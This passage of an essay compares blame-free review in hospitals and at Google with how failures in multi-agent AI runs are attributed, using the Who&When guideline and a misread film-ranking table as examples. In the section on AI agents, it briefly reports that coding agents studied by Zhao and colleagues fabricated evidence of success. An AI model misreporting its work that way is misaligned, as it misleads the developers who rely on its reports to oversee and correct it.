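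Edmondson could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. Her most direct measures of fear also gave weaker results. For example, the survey item on whether a unit holds mistakes against people had a correlation of only 0.44, which could easily be chance with eight units. The study is most useful as a warning about error counts, because a unit with few recorded errors may be reporting few of the errors it makes.

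Later studies have the same problem. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on psychological safety, the belief that people can speak openly at work. Of the nine studies it found with objective measures of patient safety, five showed a significant link. In two of those five, staff who felt safer reported fewer errors, the opposite of Edmondson's result. Those teams may have made fewer errors, or something else may have reduced reporting. The review drew no clear conclusion.

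Hospitals can also adopt a policy without changing how they treat people. PSNet's *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (2018) describes a survey of 270 US hospitals about "just culture", a version of blame-free review that still allows discipline for reckless conduct. According to HealthExec's *'Just Culture' has failed to eliminate 'culture of blame' in hospitals*, 211 of them had adopted it, and more than half thought it had helped. But the hospitals showed no improvement in how punitively they responded to errors, and adoption was not associated with their quality ratings.

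*From blame to learning* (Badran, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result from a hospital in Cairo, where 70 head nurses took eight training sessions on just culture. Among 400 staff nurses, the average score on a 9-to-45 scale of silent behaviour fell from 31.8 to 19.7. The nurses also said they reported errors more often. But the study had no comparison group and relied on questionnaires, so some nurses may have given the answers they thought the hospital wanted. The table of head nurses' knowledge levels also accounts for only 50 of the 70. The evidence that fear suppresses reporting is stronger than the evidence that removing that fear makes patients safer.

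### Just culture and the case for accountability

Marx argues that no organisation can let people report any conduct at all without consequences. In the 2007 interview, he divides conduct into human error, which is inadvertent; at-risk behaviour, which means taking a shortcut without seeing the danger; and reckless behaviour, which means knowingly putting others in danger. The table applies these categories to three cases from his 2001 guide:

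| Conduct | What happened | Harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | A technologist was interrupted and then fetched the wrong units of blood. A colleague noticed in time. | None | Recheck the order after every interruption |
| At-risk behaviour | The phlebotomist labelled tubes away from the bedside. | Transfusion reaction | Coaching, and a better way to label tubes |
| Reckless behaviour | A technologist avoided a supervisor she disliked by skipping a required check and forging a colleague's initials. | None | Discipline |

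Under just culture, the response depends on the choice a person made, not on the outcome. The technologist who forged the initials faces discipline even though the patient got the right blood, and the phlebotomist gets coaching even though her patient was harmed. This rule is hard to apply because reviewers judge the same care more harshly when the injury is permanent, as Caplan and colleagues found with anaesthesiologists.

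Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in 2009 that blame-free review can excuse carelessness. Their main example was hand hygiene, as Neerukonda explains in *Medical Error and Individual Accountability* (2011). Some hospitals had spent up to a decade on information campaigns and well-placed gel dispensers, yet very few kept compliance above 80 percent. Wachter and Pronovost concluded that the remaining problem was a lack of accountability and proposed penalties for repeated violations, such as suspending a doctor's hospital privileges for a week or two.

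*Personal accountability in healthcare* (Wachter, 2012) lists six conditions for penalizing clinicians who don't follow a safety practice. The safety problem must be important, and strong evidence must show that the practice reduces harm. Clinicians must know the evidence and understand what the hospital expects of them. The hospital must make the practice easy to follow and check compliance fairly and openly.

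Dekker and Hugh (2010) replied that in a two-year study of a large facility, penalties had led people to hide the evidence of undesirable behaviour rather than stop it, and that intervention by colleagues had worked better. In a letter published with theirs, Harry Peled asked who decides which rules deserve enforcement. Safety organisations had told doctors to keep the blood sugar of critically ill patients within a narrow range. A trial later showed that this caused more deaths than looser control, so penalties would have punished the doctors who were right not to comply.

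Wachter and Pronovost answered that penalties are appropriate only for breaking simple rules backed by strong evidence, and suggested using video surveillance and secret monitoring to detect violations. Their case for penalties is incomplete, because the failure of education and reminders doesn't show that punishment would work. But their conditions narrow the dispute considerably, since they require a hospital to improve its system before it punishes anyone.

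### Blameless postmortems at Google

Software firms use a similar kind of review, the blameless postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering (keeping large online services running), defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the root causes and the actions that should prevent a recurrence. Teams decide in advance which events require one. Common triggers include data loss, a visible outage and a failure of the monitoring system. Senior engineers then check that the draft is complete, the root-cause analysis is deep enough and the fixes have the right priority.

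In a blame-free review, reviewers assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. They therefore ask why someone's information was wrong or incomplete. In one example, an engineer released a change that unexpectedly took down a critical service for four minutes. He reversed it immediately and described the incident at a company meeting, where colleagues applauded him and gave him two bonuses.

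Google credits this culture with fewer outages but gives no figures or comparison to support the claim. It also acknowledges that postmortems are hard to write without blame, because they identify the actions that led to the incident. A blameless postmortem can therefore identify a failing step, but it leaves out any judgement that the person who took it was careless or incompetent.

### Which arguments apply to AI agents

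Promising not to punish an AI agent would achieve nothing, because fear of dismissal is not what makes it hide mistakes. Its reports can still be false, as when the coding agents that Zhao and colleagues studied fabricated evidence of success. Developers can deal with false reports by checking them against the trace.

The argument about fear does apply to the people around the agent. A developer may have written the faulty prompt, an operator may have ignored an alert, and a vendor may lose a contract if its logs show a defect. A doctor who used an unapproved chatbot has an especially strong reason to say nothing. Mui and colleagues would review such use as a governance and workflow problem, examining the lack of testing and logging as well as the model's answer. They also recommend that the reviewing body be independent of the AI's developers and vendors, and note that existing legal protections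 for patient-safety material may support candid discussion.

Edmondson's result is a reason for companies not to compare teams by the number of agent failures they report. A team that reads its traces carefully will find more failures than a team that doesn't. If managers reward low counts, developers have an incentive to stop looking for failures.

Just culture's categories also fit the people better than they fit the agent. A developer who misjudges a tool's limits has made an error. One who skips the usual tests to meet a deadline, believing the change is harmless, has taken a risky shortcut. A vendor employee who falsifies test results has acted recklessly, even if no user is harmed.

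The argument about system causes also applies to agents, with one difference. Google argues for fixing systems on the grounds that nobody can "fix" people, but developers can change an agent's prompt or replace its model, so the individual agent is a reasonable target for repair. Even so, a new model will work with the same tools, handoffs and instructions, including any faults in them.

The "substitution test" from medicine can help a developer decide what to fix. As Wachter describes it, reviewers judge whether others with similar experience would probably have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. A hospital has to guess, but a developer can give several models the same history and have each take the next step. If most of them misread the ranking table in the film run, the developer should change the table or the procedure. If only the Assistant's model misreads it, replacing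 that model may be enough.

### One culprit, or an owner for every fix

Zhang and colleagues' annotation guideline for Who&When is the opposite of blame-free review. It required annotators to name one agent for every failure, even when none had made an obvious mistake, and allowed for "some subjectivity" in the choice.

This rule gives every run a label that a program can score, but it doesn't allow for a failure that no agent caused, such as a harness crash. The annotators sometimes visited websites to check whether an agent had missed the information or the site didn't have it. They had to name an agent in both cases, even though these are very different findings. They could explain the difference in their written reasons, but agent and step accuracy don't take those reasons into account.

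Mui and colleagues want review to be "blame-free but not accountability-free". They hold the owner of each corrective action accountable, rather than choosing between blaming the AI system and blaming the clinician. Unlike Who&When, their framework assigns someone to make each repair and does not need to identify a culprit.

Their methotrexate case lists five corrective actions for one wrong recommendation, from an automatic check of the dosing frequency to monitoring for similar events. The five published cases are only illustrations, but none of them includes an owner or a deadline for any action, which is the part of the framework that is supposed to provide accountability.

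### One failed run written up in two ways

The film run shows how much the format can change a finding. Under the Who&When guideline, the record could read:

> Responsible agent: Assistant. Failing step: 16. Reason: the Assistant counted *Wonder Woman 1984* among the top ten films and left out *Demon Slayer*.

This is accurate, and it suggests telling the Assistant to read tables more carefully. Doing so is like retraining a nurse, which Wu and colleagues call a weak action.

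A blame-free review of the same run could record these conditions:

| Condition | Fix | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| The table continued below tenth place, so the Assistant had to find the cut-off itself. | Return only the rows the question asks about | Developer of the browsing agent |
| The Assistant compared the rankings by reading them. | Compare long lists with a script | Developer of the Assistant |
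| The wrong count reached the final answer without correction. | Recount from the original table before answering | Developer of the orchestrator |
| The answer was only a number, so a user could not see which films the system had counted. | List the matching films with the answer | Developer of the user interface |

This account still includes the misreading at step 16, but only one of the four fixes changes how the Assistant works. The other three would help even if the Assistant's model misread another table. The last fix would give a user a chance to notice the error, though it would not prevent it.

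The developer can test the fixes separately. For example, suppose the Assistant misreads the table in 40 percent of attempts and no other errors occur. If shortening the table halves the misreadings, the system's error rate falls to 20 percent. If a recount catches three-quarters of the misreadings, the rate falls to 10 percent. Using both lowers it to 5 percent (0.40 × 0.5 × 0.25), provided the recount catches the same share of the remaining misreadings. In this example, the recount is the better single fix, although it acts after the step that the label identifies.

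Reviewers can nearly always add another condition to a list of conditions, and a list of 20 doesn't show a developer which to address first. Some conditions may have had no effect on the failure. The shorter table, for instance, is a plausible fix that might make no difference in a replay. Concluding that "the system" failed can also leave everyone waiting for someone else to act.

The best argument for naming a single step is that it tells the developer where to start reading and that replay can test it directly. The label doesn't have to judge the agent, and the same record can list the conditions that contributed to the failure, with an owner for each fix. The record should also allow "no failing step" for runs in which the source was offline or the harness crashed. A developer who opens the film run at step 16 will see the misread table first, and can then ask why the Assistant was reading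 it without a script.
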